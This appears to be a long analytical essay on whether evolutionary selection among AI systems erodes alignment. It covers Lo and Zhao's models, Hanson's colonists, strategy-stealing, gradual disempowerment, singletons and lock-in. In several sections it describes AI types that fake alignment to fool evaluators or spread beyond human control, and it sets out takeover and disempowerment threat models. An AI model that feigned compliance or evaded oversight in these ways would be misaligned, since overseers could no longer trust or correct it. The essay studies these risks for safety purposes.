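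Lo and Zhao treat careful targeting as an inherited trait, so it spreads or disappears over human generations. This seems much too slow to be realistic. A company can stop paying for safety audits in a single budget round, and a government can just as quickly make audits compulsory or fund them from taxes. The incentive to free-ride is real, but the model leaves out ways people can deal with it.

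### When some help isn't enough

Selection might favour some helpful behaviour but too little to keep humans alive. In the model, aligned activity speeds up human population growth and self-directed activity slows it, and both effects get stronger as the number of AIs per human rises. Let β₊ be the benefit from a unit of aligned activity and β₋ the harm from a unit of self-directed activity. If AI can outgrow humans unaided and its influence has no upper limit, the human population survives in the long run only if the aligned share is above

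β₋/(β₊ + β₋).

If a unit of aligned activity does as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm, at least half of AI activity must be aligned. In the example, perfect targeting achieves 20%, which would be enough only if a unit of aligned activity did more than four times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity did harm. Targeting with 90% accuracy achieves 8%, which would require nearly twelve times as much good.

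AIs that can't restore themselves at all are less dangerous, even if they rarely help. As the human population declines, humans become less able to restore AI, so each shock destroys more of the AI population. With fewer AIs to harm them, humans can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that in this case AI can't drive the human population to zero, although the two populations may rise and fall repeatedly.

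Self-restoration removes this protection, and the outcome can then depend on luck. One set of 1,000 simulations used the same starting conditions and varied only when shocks occurred. A growing human population could provide more restoration, which encouraged alignment, while a growing AI population made misalignment more harmful. Alignment reached the level humans needed within ten human generations in 52% of the runs. Early shocks tended to help people because they slowed AI growth.

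No one knows how much self-directed AI would reduce human numbers. An AI instance that only copies itself would use electricity and land that people might want, but Lo and Zhao assume the harm instead of deriving it from an account of how AI and people would compete for resources.

### Why harsh penalties can favour pretence

While people still control which AIs spread, they can punish bad behaviour as well as reward good behaviour. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that removes a fraction of the successors of any instance that evaluators judge to be self-directed. Evaluators misjudge 10% of honest cases in either direction. Four types of AI compete:

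- A self-directed type accepts the risk of a penalty.
- A compliant type helps people, at a cost of 10%.
- A display type stays self-directed but spends 15% on appearing aligned, and always succeeds.
- An escape type spends 20% on spreading through channels that people don't control.

The table shows how many successors each type leaves, compared with a self-directed instance that nobody penalises.

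| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A harsher penalty hurts compliant AIs more, because evaluators wrongly punish some of them, but doesn't affect AIs that successfully pretend to comply.

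Better evaluation therefore does more good than harsher punishment. If the error rate for honest cases fell below about 5.6%, compliance would do better than pretence even at the maximum penalty. But if pretending took less effort than helping, no penalty would make compliance the better strategy. These results assume that evaluators never catch a pretender, much as Harris's result on deception assumed that deceiving people always benefits the deceiver.

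Penalties also work only while people can enforce them. Suppose that helping people lowers an AI's fitness by 5%, that there are 50 AI generations per human generation, and that there are 999 aligned instances for every self-directed one when human control ends. If people no longer favour aligned AIs and shocks are rare, the ratio of aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 77 to 1 after one human generation, 6 to 1 after two, and 0.5 to 1 after three. Almost all AI would still behave well for the first few decades, so people could easily conclude that they no longer needed controls.

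People might also lose the ability to enforce penalties because AI is so reliable. Lo and Zhao apply the same reasoning about insurance to humans, who can either keep the ability to manage without AI or rely on it completely. If keeping that ability reduces reproduction by 30%, and AI fails disastrously in 10% of human generations, selection favours choosing independence only a third of the time. As failures become rarer, people have less reason to keep the skills they would need to restrain AI.

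### What the inputs correspond to

The percentages above depend on quantities that nobody has measured. In the model, a shock is a failure that eliminates every instance that no one restores. Lo and Zhao know of no record of such events from which to estimate *p*. Ordinary outages probably don't count, because developers keep stored copies and restart them. A closer match might be a safety scandal that forces a company to withdraw a whole family of models, after which people decide which ones to bring back.

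Targeting accuracy depends on how often evaluators classify an AI correctly and how consistently institutions act on the verdict. If evaluators are right 90% of the time and institutions follow them 95% of the time, accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. In the example without rewards, selection would then favour behaviour that is only about 1% aligned.

Self-restoration is the number of instances that would be running again by the next cycle if no person helped. Some small models can install themselves on other computers, which is part of what this requires, but a lineage that had lost its power supply or source of chips would need much more.

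Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of inputs from ranges they considered illustrative, with no rewards and no self-restoration. Only 2.4% produced enough alignment for human survival. With more favourable ranges for shocks, accuracy, cost and the amount of help humans need, the figure rose to 99.7%. With the original ranges and a 20% reward, it was 36.4%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that humans will survive. They vary so widely that the model can predict little until someone measures its inputs.

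The hedge also depends on failures hitting a whole lineage at once. If they struck instances separately, a lineage would never lose everything, and selection would favour whichever action left more successors on average. With perfect targeting, and the same probability of failure and loss from helping as before, selection would favour helping only if a restored instance left at least 4.9 times as many successors as a self-directed one leaves in an ordinary generation.

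A more questionable assumption is that instances choose independently. Copies of one model share the same weights, so they may well all act alike. Lo and Zhao show that a lineage whose instances always take the same action can't hedge by mixing actions, so selection favours either full alignment or none. In the example, full alignment would require targeting accuracy of at least 99.4%, or, with perfect targeting, self-restoration below about 0.6% of human capacity. Both conditions are far stricter than before, but meeting either would produce AI that always helps, rather than helping a fifth of the time.

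The growth rate is also an imperfect guide when there are few competitors. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated finite populations in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*. They found that a higher geometric mean didn't always improve the chance of survival, and that the best strategy depended on the time span considered. A handful of AI lineages could therefore end up with a different mixture from the one the formula predicts.

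Selection for the hedge is also weak. At 90% accuracy, a lineage with the favoured 8% of aligned behaviour grows only about 0.2% faster per generation than one that never helps. If it starts at a thousandth of the other's size, it needs about 3,400 generations on average to catch up, or about 850 years at four generations a year. Most of Lo and Zhao's results on coexistence, however, assume that AI adjusts immediately.

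AIs that learn or deliberately search for better behaviour could adjust much faster. But Lo and Zhao (2026) show in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that if such an AI judges its progress by the wrong standard, more searching only takes it to the wrong behaviour sooner. An AI that planned for its lineage's survival might work out, without waiting for selection, that helping people made survival more likely. It could also work out when helping had become a net disadvantage, and stop within a single generation.

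## Would competition over very long times erode other goals?

Pursuing any goal other than growth uses resources that could have gone into growth. Even if this handicap hardly matters over a century, it can become decisive over a million years. Some writers conclude that, given enough time, agents that care only about expanding will crowd out all the others.

### A 1% handicap

Suppose two populations of AIs start at the same size, and each can grow continuously at a rate of 5% per period. One reinvests everything. The other diverts 1% of its growth to something else it values, such as art or looking after people, so it grows at 4.95%. After *t* periods, its size relative to its rival is

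e^(−0.0005*t*).

This is 95% after 100 periods, 61% after 1,000 and 0.7% after 10,000. The second population never shrinks, but its share of the total becomes negligible.

In a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom raised the worry that competition could erode other goals. He contrasted agents that care only about fitness with agents that also value things like leisure, humour and love. Evolution gave humans these tastes because they helped our ancestors, or at least didn't hurt them much. In an economy of artificial minds that can copy themselves, the same tastes might be only a disadvantage. He imagined minds that do nothing but work, and others that replace parts of themselves with more efficient modules until nobody is left to enjoy the results. He thought only global coordination could reliably prevent such outcomes.

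However, the example can't run for 10,000 periods, because the faster population would by then have multiplied by about 10²¹⁷, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The total growth available therefore matters more than the time. If the faster population multiplies by a factor *F* before it runs out of room, and the slower one diverts a share *d* of its growth, the slower population ends up at *F*^(−*d*) times the size of the faster one, whatever the growth rate.

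| Total growth of the faster population | Relative size if the other diverts 1% | Relative size if it diverts 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 93% | 50% |
| 10³⁰-fold | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10⁸⁰-fold | 16% | 0.000001% |

Diverting 1% of resources from growth wouldn't be fatal, even over growth from a single atom to every atom in the observable universe, but diverting 10% would be. This assumes that competition ends when growth does. If the populations can then take resources from each other, the one that reinvests more may keep gaining at the other's expense for as long as both exist.

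### Hanson's colonists

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson studied a contest of this kind among civilisations that colonise space. He imagined colonists who send out "seeds" to settle "oases" such as stars. Each seed that arrives grows into a colony, which launches seeds of its own. He assumed that colonists' values vary or mutate, that colonies act independently, and that nobody can enforce ownership of an unclaimed oasis, so whoever lands first gets it.

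Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives the journey. Each colony then founds two more, so the colonists at the front have growth to spare. A colony that launches earlier, with only 500 seeds ready, still replaces itself, and its descendants reach the next oasis sooner. Colonies that do this pull ahead and become the new front. The process stops only when nobody can go any faster without dying out. In Hanson's notation, colonists at the front maximise *x*/*T*, the distance covered per generation divided by the length of a generation, subject to

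*N*/*A* ≥ 1,

where *N* is the number of seeds a colony launches and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive. At the front each colony leaves, on average, exactly one successor.

If a colony at the leading edge uses time or seeds for other pursuits, it falls behind. Hanson concludes that such colonists would "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". He compares them to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

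Colonists who lose the race to the frontier would not necessarily disappear, though Hanson's model covers them in less detail. He expects those who fall behind to hurry after the others, but only if they keep their ancestors' preferences. He acknowledges that he has not looked closely at slower waves of colonists with different values, who could live on resources that grow too slowly to interest the first wave. A wave that set out from the same place at 79% of the first wave's speed would still reach about half the volume, since 0.79³ ≈ 0.49.

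Astronomy offers no real test of Hanson's model. He cites a survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars, which found that local matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light. His model can explain the unused starlight, because building a collector may take too long to be worthwhile for colonists. But he grants that the sky would look just as unremarkable if civilisations almost never started colonising.

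The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes, used selection to predict the opposite outcome. They argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after inventing apocalyptic weapons, which leaves the peaceful ones to settle the galaxy. Hanson regards such arguments as intuitive and wants explicit assumptions instead. That is reasonable, but his own model leaves out self-destruction, which drives the selection in their argument.

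Hanson (2008) later argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can predict behaviour from selection because genes, animals and tribes compete on large scales with little coordination. Under a single decision-making order, or singleton, we could no longer predict behaviour this way.

### Distance, speed and the number of generations

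Growth through space can't stay exponential, because nothing travels faster than light. A civilisation that expands in all directions at a constant speed fills a volume proportional to the cube of time. If two such civilisations start far apart and one expands 1% more slowly, it always holds about 97% as much volume as the other (0.99³), so its disadvantage doesn't compound.

If two civilisations start close together and expand at different speeds, the faster one may surround the slower and take nearly everything beyond it, depending on how much slower the other is. Over a billion light-years, a civilisation that is 1% slower falls ten million light-years behind. One that is slower by a part in a trillion falls a thousandth of a light-year behind, which a nine-hour head start would cancel. In an endless universe, even that lag would eventually matter. In ours, the expansion of space carries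 distant galaxies away, so civilisations can compete over only some billions of light-years.

Selection also needs generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so evolutionary pressure acts on them many times, whereas colonisation by long-range probes involves few generations. *Relativistic Colonization* discusses one such plan, in which a single solar system sends a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, and copies of each probe then spread to the stars there.

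If settlers crossed a billion light-years in hops of 100 light-years, they would go through ten million generations, enough for a variant with a 1% advantage per generation to take over. If most stars were two generations from home, the same advantage would multiply the variant's odds by only 1.02. So competition over very long times would favour expansionist goals much less if a few launches from one place settled most of the universe.

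### Expand first, spend later

The main reply to the erosion argument is that pursuing other goals need not slow an agent's expansion. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people, or with paperclips, can expand as fast as a pure replicator and start on its final goal once there is nothing left to claim. Its probes must carry a lot of technical knowledge anyway, and instructions for what to do afterwards would add almost nothing to their mass. Since resources help with nearly any goal, the agent has good reason to expand first. Competition at the frontier would then remove agents that divert resources to their final goals early, whatever those goals are, and leave patient agents of every kind.

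Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) discusses a similar idea about AI. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI might do to influence the distant future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning resources and power that they can later use for whatever they decide they want. The name comes from a proof that the second player in certain symmetrical games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too.

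If the assumption holds, each goal keeps roughly the share of influence it had at the start. The erosion argument then fails, and the outcome depends on who holds resources when the competition begins. Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments and discussed ways it could fail.

### Who can afford to wait?

The reply works only for agents willing to postpone what they want. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and saves all of it, while people control 99% but save only a tenth. The AI then has 1 unit saved against 9.9 for people, so its share of long-term influence is about 9% instead of 1%. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage that leaves the basic dynamics unchanged. He is right if people leave the saved tenth to grow untouched. If they instead spend part of its growth in every period, their loss compounds, as in the 1% example.

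The AI researcher Wei Dai objected in the comments that even a one-time loss could deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value. Christiano agreed that people might neglect the long-term future, and added that some might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Selection therefore does favor some goals over others, depending on how patiently an agent pursues them. An agent that discounts the future by 6% per period has no reason to wait if its resources grow by 5%. It could turn 100 units into 105, but it would value those 105 units at only about 99 today. In Hanson's model, the colonists in a steady wave have unlimited patience for investments that keep up with the wave. An agent can have that kind of patience even if its only final goal is to make paperclips.

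It must also keep the same goal throughout the wait. Computers can do this far better than genes, because they can compare several copies and correct any that differs from the rest. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, two of them will be wrong there only about three times in a trillion. This protects against copying errors, but not against an agent's bad reasoning about changes to itself, which Tětek and colleagues studied.

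### Keeping what you have saved

At some point the patient agent has to stop accumulating resources and start using them for its other goals. If a rival is still putting everything into weapons, the agent may then lose what it saved. When attack is easier than defence, it is never safe to make this switch. An agent that knew this would behave like a pure replicator forever, even though it still wanted something else.

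Defenders may have an advantage in interstellar conflict, since attackers would have to cross enormous distances. A settler that couldn't hold out indefinitely might also use up its resources before an attack arrived. Hanson assumes that the first seed to land keeps its oasis, and he ignores differences in the resources needed to defend it. His colonists compete only for unclaimed sites, so nothing in his model implies that a settled colony with patient, non-expansionist goals would lose its home.

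Competing to expand could also use up most of the resources at stake. *Space races* asks whether it would be rational to use much of the available resources on expansion, or whether even very aggressive species would leave a lot behind. If keeping pace meant using 90% of the resources at every star, patient agents would keep their goals but have only a tenth of the resources left to pursue them. The pressure should ease towards the end, because agents that reach the last sites gain nothing by racing further.

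### Can people copy an AI's strategy?

Even patient owners with secure property will fall behind if they can't match what their rivals do. Dai's strongest objection to Christiano is that people make mistakes and may fail to understand a complex strategy, let alone copy it. An AI that defers to its users will go along with their mistakes, whereas an unaligned AI can exploit them.

Christiano replied that people needn't understand the strategy. They could ask their AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", and leave the methods to it. Dai suspected that Christiano was assuming narrow instructions when he argued that such an AI would be safe, and broad ones when he argued that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that he had always meant the preferences people would have on reflection. People would still need an AI they could trust with such a broad instruction,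 so the assumption is most plausible if developers have already learned to build AI that reliably does what people want. Otherwise, goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, may have a lasting advantage, because developers can train AI to pursue them more effectively.

### Goals that cost something now

An agent that wants paperclips can expand first and make them later, but some goals apply from the start. People want to stay alive during the expansion, and an AI that values honesty has to be honest even while its rivals lie. Someone who wants to protect inhabited planets can't use them for fuel and make up for it afterward.

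How much this matters depends on whether the amount an agent diverts from growth increases as the agent grows. Suppose the second population in the first example diverts a fixed amount each period, equal to 1% of its initial growth. Its size relative to its rival falls to 99% and stays there, because the fixed amount becomes an ever smaller share of its growth. If it always diverted 1% of its growth, its relative size would keep falling towards zero.

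Keeping the present human population alive on Earth would take a roughly fixed amount of resources, which would be a tiny share of what an AI civilisation spanning many stars had. A rule that it must give a tenth of everything it acquires to others, or turn down one profitable opportunity in ten, would be far harder to sustain, because the sacrifice would grow in proportion to the civilisation. Long-run competition therefore seems to threaten some values much more than others, and human survival isn't among those that require the most resources.

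Humans could still be in danger early on, when supporting them takes a large share of total resources. If a population had to give up a fixed amount of resources equal to all of its initial growth, it could not grow at all.

### Firms and states that no longer need people

A plan to expand first and spend later requires someone with the power to end the expansion. In a company or a government, it may be unclear who has that power. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over such institutions without any AI trying to seize control.

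Governments serve their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticizes the paper it responds to but credits it with a good point about cultural evolution. Until now, cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, in order to compete, but this constraint disappears once AI does the work.

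Suppose a state puts a fifth of its potential growth into its citizens' health, education and comfort. While the citizens produce most of its output, this spending may pay for itself, and a rival that cuts it will fall behind. If AI produces nearly everything, the same spending lowers the state's growth rate by 20%. By the time the rival has grown 1,000-fold, the generous state is about a quarter of the rival's size (1,000^(−0.2) ≈ 0.25).

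That disadvantage is serious but not necessarily fatal. The generous state has also grown about 250-fold and might be strong enough to deter an attack. It could also make its long-run handicap much smaller by holding its spending on citizens at a fixed, comfortable level. But governments that feel threatened may not plan that far ahead.

In this scenario, each AI may do exactly what its company or ministry asks and have no wish to survive, yet the institutions that persist are those that spend least on people. Selection would then act on firms and states, even if no AI had an evolutionary goal. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions isn't enough.

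### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people might lose power but doubts that everyone would. People will stop earning wages, but some will still own the companies, data centres and land. If AIs don't earn wages, all income goes to these owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition may drive those wages down to subsistence because AIs are easy to copy, and governments can tax whatever is left. Owners can also compete without giving up their property by letting AI invest it without any oversight.

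On this view, power would probably become extremely concentrated among a few humans. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and strong reasons to make a deal. In the worst case, they could retreat to a bunker while their AI delegates competed, then take charge of the winnings. This is another case of strategy-stealing and depends on the same conditions. The response includes a guess that, if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is one-tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

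This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but people who own no capital can take little reassurance from it. It also relies on property rights, which are only as secure as the states that enforce them. An owner whose AI makes every decision has a legal claim on the proceeds, but it is worth nothing if the courts, police and army no longer answer to people.

The same response also attempts a more convincing version of the threat, in which there are about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, and using slightly misaligned AI brings a competitive advantage. People come to think it is fine for AI to pursue some of its own aims, stop caring about what happens in 20 years, and prefer AIs that play down the danger. Those who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks. Selection here acts on people's beliefs,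 and it removes the patience and foresight that the "expand first, spend later" reply needs.

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out politics. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens disempowerment, but none that slows it. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which Jedlička finds implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies. People also act on their expectations, so a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail as customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, if people expect powerful AI, their reactions could include mass movements or major conflict before the technology arrives, and change its course.

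Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the drift would continue uninterrupted, but resistance might still fail, and its chances depend on when it starts. A general strike can bring down a government that needs workers, but it would have no effect once the government's factories, offices and army run without them.

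## Could selection among AIs be stopped?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, quotes the technologist Perry Metzger, who thought that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation". But Metzger also said that selection depends on limited resources and on several competing actors that can pass on their characteristics. People might therefore be able to stop selection, unlike gravitation, by removing one of these conditions.

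### Removing one requirement at a time

Selection requires variation, so people could try to prevent it by allowing only identical copies of an approved AI and shutting down any that differed. Computers can check that copies are identical with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of a file does. But AIs that must stay identical can't learn from experience, and they would all share any flaw.

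Developers could remove heredity by building every new AI from an approved master version instead of from whichever predecessor did best. AIs could still differ, and some could be more popular than others, but later AIs would not inherit those differences. Developers would also lose anything useful the AIs had learned in use.

Giving each type of AI a fixed quota of computing power, however well it performed, would remove differences in fitness. Flattering users or deceiving evaluators would not get a model more computing power, but neither would being useful, so few developers would accept such quotas voluntarily.

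Ending scarcity wouldn't be enough to stop selection. Plentiful computing power would keep slower-copying AIs running, but they would still become a tiny minority, as with Lewontin's bacteria. Someone would have to limit how many copies each type made.

Each of these remedies is expensive, so people are more likely to weaken selection than to stop it. The selection term in the Price equation depends on how much a trait varies, how much fitness varies, and how strongly the two are correlated. Halving all three would cut the change due to selection to an eighth, if mean fitness stayed the same. According to a later summary of Yudkowsky's post, large cumulative effects also require accurate inheritance, new variation, frequent births, and a correlation that lasts for many generations.

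These conditions are demanding, but they matter most for building something complicated, such as an eye. A replicator can lose a safeguard in a single step. Suppose it carries an instruction to stop copying after ten generations, and one copy loses the instruction. That copy's descendants will keep multiplying after all the others have stopped. Selection also doesn't always need hundreds of generations. Breeders have produced striking changes in animals in about six to twelve, according to a reply in an early mailing-list debate about Darwinian dynamics and superintelligence.

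### A single order at the top

A government can change what its own market rewards, but it can't easily control what other countries do. Suppose one country taxes the less cautious AI agents described earlier, so that their users pay for all the damage they cause. If the agents do most of their damage abroad, a country without the tax will gain at its neighbours' expense by using them, and they will spread from there.

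*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could apply the same tax everywhere, and no outsider could profit from refusing it. Bostrom calls this "deliberately reshaping the fitness function". AIs could still multiply, but the singleton would influence which kinds did.

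A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom even imagines one without a government, based on a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents had adopted the code and could tell who complied, the rest would have a selfish reason to join.

A singleton doesn't have to be oppressive. Bostrom compares one possible singleton to a liberal democracy, where people pursue very different goals under common laws. Another might be a machine that enforced a few background rules and was otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. Companies could compete, cultures could change, and the singleton could even use evolutionary algorithms to increase diversity. Selection would continue inside it, much as it does among a breeder's dogs. The inhabitants might also be able to change the singleton's goals, if its constitution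 allowed it.

Distance would make it hard for a singleton to control colonies around other stars. If a colony 1,000 light-years away starts copying itself without limit, the news takes 1,000 years to reach the centre and a reply takes another 1,000. The singleton would therefore have to send its rules, and the means of enforcing them, with the first settlers. If a world government on Earth had already let independent colonies leave, it wouldn't be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and Hanson's race for the frontier could go ahead.

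Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. Human societies have grown from bands to city-states, nations and international bodies. Better surveillance or lie detection could make central control easier, though cryptography could make it harder. The historical trend is fairly weak evidence, because it has never produced a single state that ruled the whole world.

### Futures that almost nobody would choose

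In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future might still be good, since the definition concerns only how it comes about.

His main historical example is agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so there were more of them. When growing populations fought over territory, farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming until nearly everyone farmed, and people had no way to decide collectively, across the world, whether this should happen.

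Farming could spread even if farmers didn't want as many descendants as possible. An evolutionary future in Assadi's sense therefore doesn't require any human or AI to have an evolutionary goal.

Assadi considers three things that could prevent such a future:

- A *world government* could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that few people want.
- *Strong multilateral coordination* could let independent states enforce similar limits on each other.
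- A *strong defensive advantage* could let each group ignore its competitors. Before ships could cross the ocean, the sea protected hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands from farmers. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe may protect groups of galaxies from each other in the same way.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are absent, its probability is at least

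P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each of the later probabilities assumes that the earlier safeguards are absent. With illustrative values of 70%, 60% and 50%, the result is 21%. Getting it below 1% would take something like 20% for each, which is a lot of confidence about the distant future. (If humanity might first go extinct or lose power to AI, the result has to be multiplied by the chance that it doesn't.)

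The weak point of the 21% estimate is its assumption that an evolutionary future is certain without these safeguards. Patient agents that expand first and pursue their other goals later might keep those goals through a long period of competition, although they would need some security at the end of it. If the chance of an evolutionary future without the safeguards were only 50%, the estimate would fall to about 10%. Assadi offers no estimates of his own, and his formula is most useful for showing what someone must believe to dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary future.

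He also cautions against taking much comfort from the fact that countries today keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Technology now changes so fast that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage. If progress eventually slows, the same competition could last long enough to remove the less suited ones.

### Preserving values by exact copying

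A singleton might end competition, but its values could still change. One source of change is that people die and their successors often disagree with them. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could remove this source of change and pursue one set of values for millions of years or more. Assadi defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can.

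Assadi, who cites their work, explains why AGI would be better than a written constitution at preserving values. It could store far more detail than a book, correct copying errors, and respond intelligently to physical threats to its computers. It wouldn't age, and if its goals drifted, someone could restore an earlier version. By Riedel's definition, given in *what is lock in*, an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they don't change over time. Harris's locked copies, which produce only more locked copies, would have a similar effect.

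The copying itself is the easy part. As noted earlier, a majority vote among three copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error, fails about three times in a trillion. A one-terabyte file has 8 trillion bits, so a single round of voting would still leave about 24 errors. More copies solve this quickly:

| Copies of the file | Expected wrong bits after one vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 million |
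| 3 | 24 |
| 5 | 0.00008 |
| 9 | 0.000000000000001 |

With nine copies and a vote every day, the chance of even one wrong bit in a million years would be less than one in a million. This calculation assumes that failures are independent. An attacker who altered most of the copies, or a bug in the vote-counting program, would defeat the scheme.

But an instruction's effect can change even if its wording is preserved. The United States Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" in the same words since 1791, but judges' views of what those words cover have changed a great deal. An AI permanently instructed to protect people would have to decide whether "people" included a computer simulation of a human brain, or someone who had replaced most of their brain with electronics. Its answer would depend on what else it had learned.

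Copying the whole AI, not just its instructions, would also preserve how it interprets them, but only until the copy learned something new. An AI that never learned would become less and less able to understand the world it was supposed to govern. One compromise is to let working AIs learn while keeping a frozen original as a judge, restarted from the same state for every case. The judge couldn't drift, but it would depend on the working AIs to explain unfamiliar facts, and an AI that had drifted might mislead it.

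Exact copying therefore rules out random mutation as a serious cause of changing values. But values could still change through learning, and the most ambitious argument that selection can't be stopped relies on this.

### Could a single AI evolve from within?

The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research, call their argument "substrate-needs convergence". A substrate is the physical material something is made of. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for general readers, concludes that long-term control of AGI from outside is "strictly impossible", and that any use of AGI will eventually end all carbon-based life on Earth.

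The argument applies to AI that can maintain itself without people, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Hardware wears out, so such an AI must keep making new parts. It must also keep learning, because its surroundings change.
2. Its parts and code will therefore vary.
3. Some variants will have effects that help them last longer or spread further, and these will become more common. Nothing has to intend this.
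4. A control system can detect and correct only a small fraction of the effects that all these parts have on the world, whereas selection can act on any of them.
5. Machines and people need different conditions. For example, making chips involves melting silicon at about 1,400 °C, and computers don't need breathable air.
6. Selection will therefore gradually favour effects that suit machines, until people can no longer survive.

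Landry and Ellen argue that even a singleton, one worldwide AI, is a population of parts that can compete, so having no rivals doesn't make it safe. A human body is also one individual, and lines of cells inside it can still evolve into cancer. This is a real gap in the idea that a singleton would end selection just by being alone.

One reply is that error correction would keep the parts from varying. Landry and Ellen accept that a computer can repair a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored copy, but they are more concerned about errors that no such comparison can reveal, such as a newly learned skill that is harmless in most situations and dangerous in a few. They are right that such errors are much harder to find.

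A better reply is that manufactured hardware inherits traits only weakly. If a factory makes each new chip from a stored design, an unusually durable chip doesn't pass on its durability. Variation in the factory's equipment might lead it to produce some kinds of part slightly more often than others, but this is a weak form of inheritance compared with DNA. Learned code is more of a problem, since AIs can copy it directly. An AI trying to prevent internal evolution would have to test such code before letting it spread, which would slow its learning.

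Landry and Ellen also argue that anyone who denies that evolution will occur must believe that none of an enormous number of variants will ever gain an advantage. But a variant can have an advantage and still disappear. If a variant spreads 1% faster than the rest and inspections remove 5% of its carriers each generation, its numbers relative to the rest are multiplied by 1.01 × 0.95 ≈ 0.96 each generation, so they halve about every 17 generations. The controller only has to remove the variant faster than it spreads, not predict everything it might do. The danger is that inspections favour variants that escape them, as Ofria's inspections did in Avida.

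Control doesn't require a model of every interaction either. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without tracking the air molecules. An AI that cared about people could monitor temperature, oxygen and toxins, and reverse any change that threatened people, whatever the cause. This would fail if the harm was irreversible by the time the AI noticed it, or if the AI no longer cared. Landry and Ellen expect the AI to stop caring, because protecting people limits the machinery's growth and selection would therefore work against that goal. But the outcome depends on whether selection is stronger than correction, and they haven't shown that selection must always be stronger.

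The cancer comparison gives some reason to think selection could be contained, since most people die of something else even though their bodies contain tens of trillions of cells. But evolution could improve the body's defences only because individuals with poor defences died and others survived to reproduce. There would be only one singleton, so its defences would have to work without that kind of trial and error, and for as long as it existed.

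Their timescale is the least convincing part. They expect human extinction within a few centuries at most, partly because of an extrapolation of the growth in energy use. If energy use kept growing at its historical rate, they say, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. But this would also be true if people used all the energy themselves. The extrapolation is a reason to think that energy use on Earth can't keep growing at this rate, but it doesn't show how fast parts of an AI would evolve.

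They haven't calculated that speed, and it could vary widely. In the earlier example, a variant with a 1% advantage needed 694 generations. That would take nearly 3,500 years for hardware that lasts five years, but about 13 years for code that the AI replaces every week. Both figures assume that nobody removes the variant.

### Licences, treaties and bans

Müller and colleagues want complete central control of AI reproduction. Weaker limits could also help, and they act on different parts of the process:

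| Measure | How it would limit selection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for large numbers of copies | An AI can't spread just by being good at spreading | Small models can run on unlicensed devices |
| A ban on releasing self-replicating agents | Fewer lineages start outside human control | One violation may be enough |
| Tests before an AI-designed successor can run | Fewer dangerous variants enter the population | Successors may learn to pass the tests |
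| A minimum time between generations | Advantages take longer to build up | Faster rivals gain ground |
| A treaty between states | States have less reason to abandon the other limits | Members may cheat |

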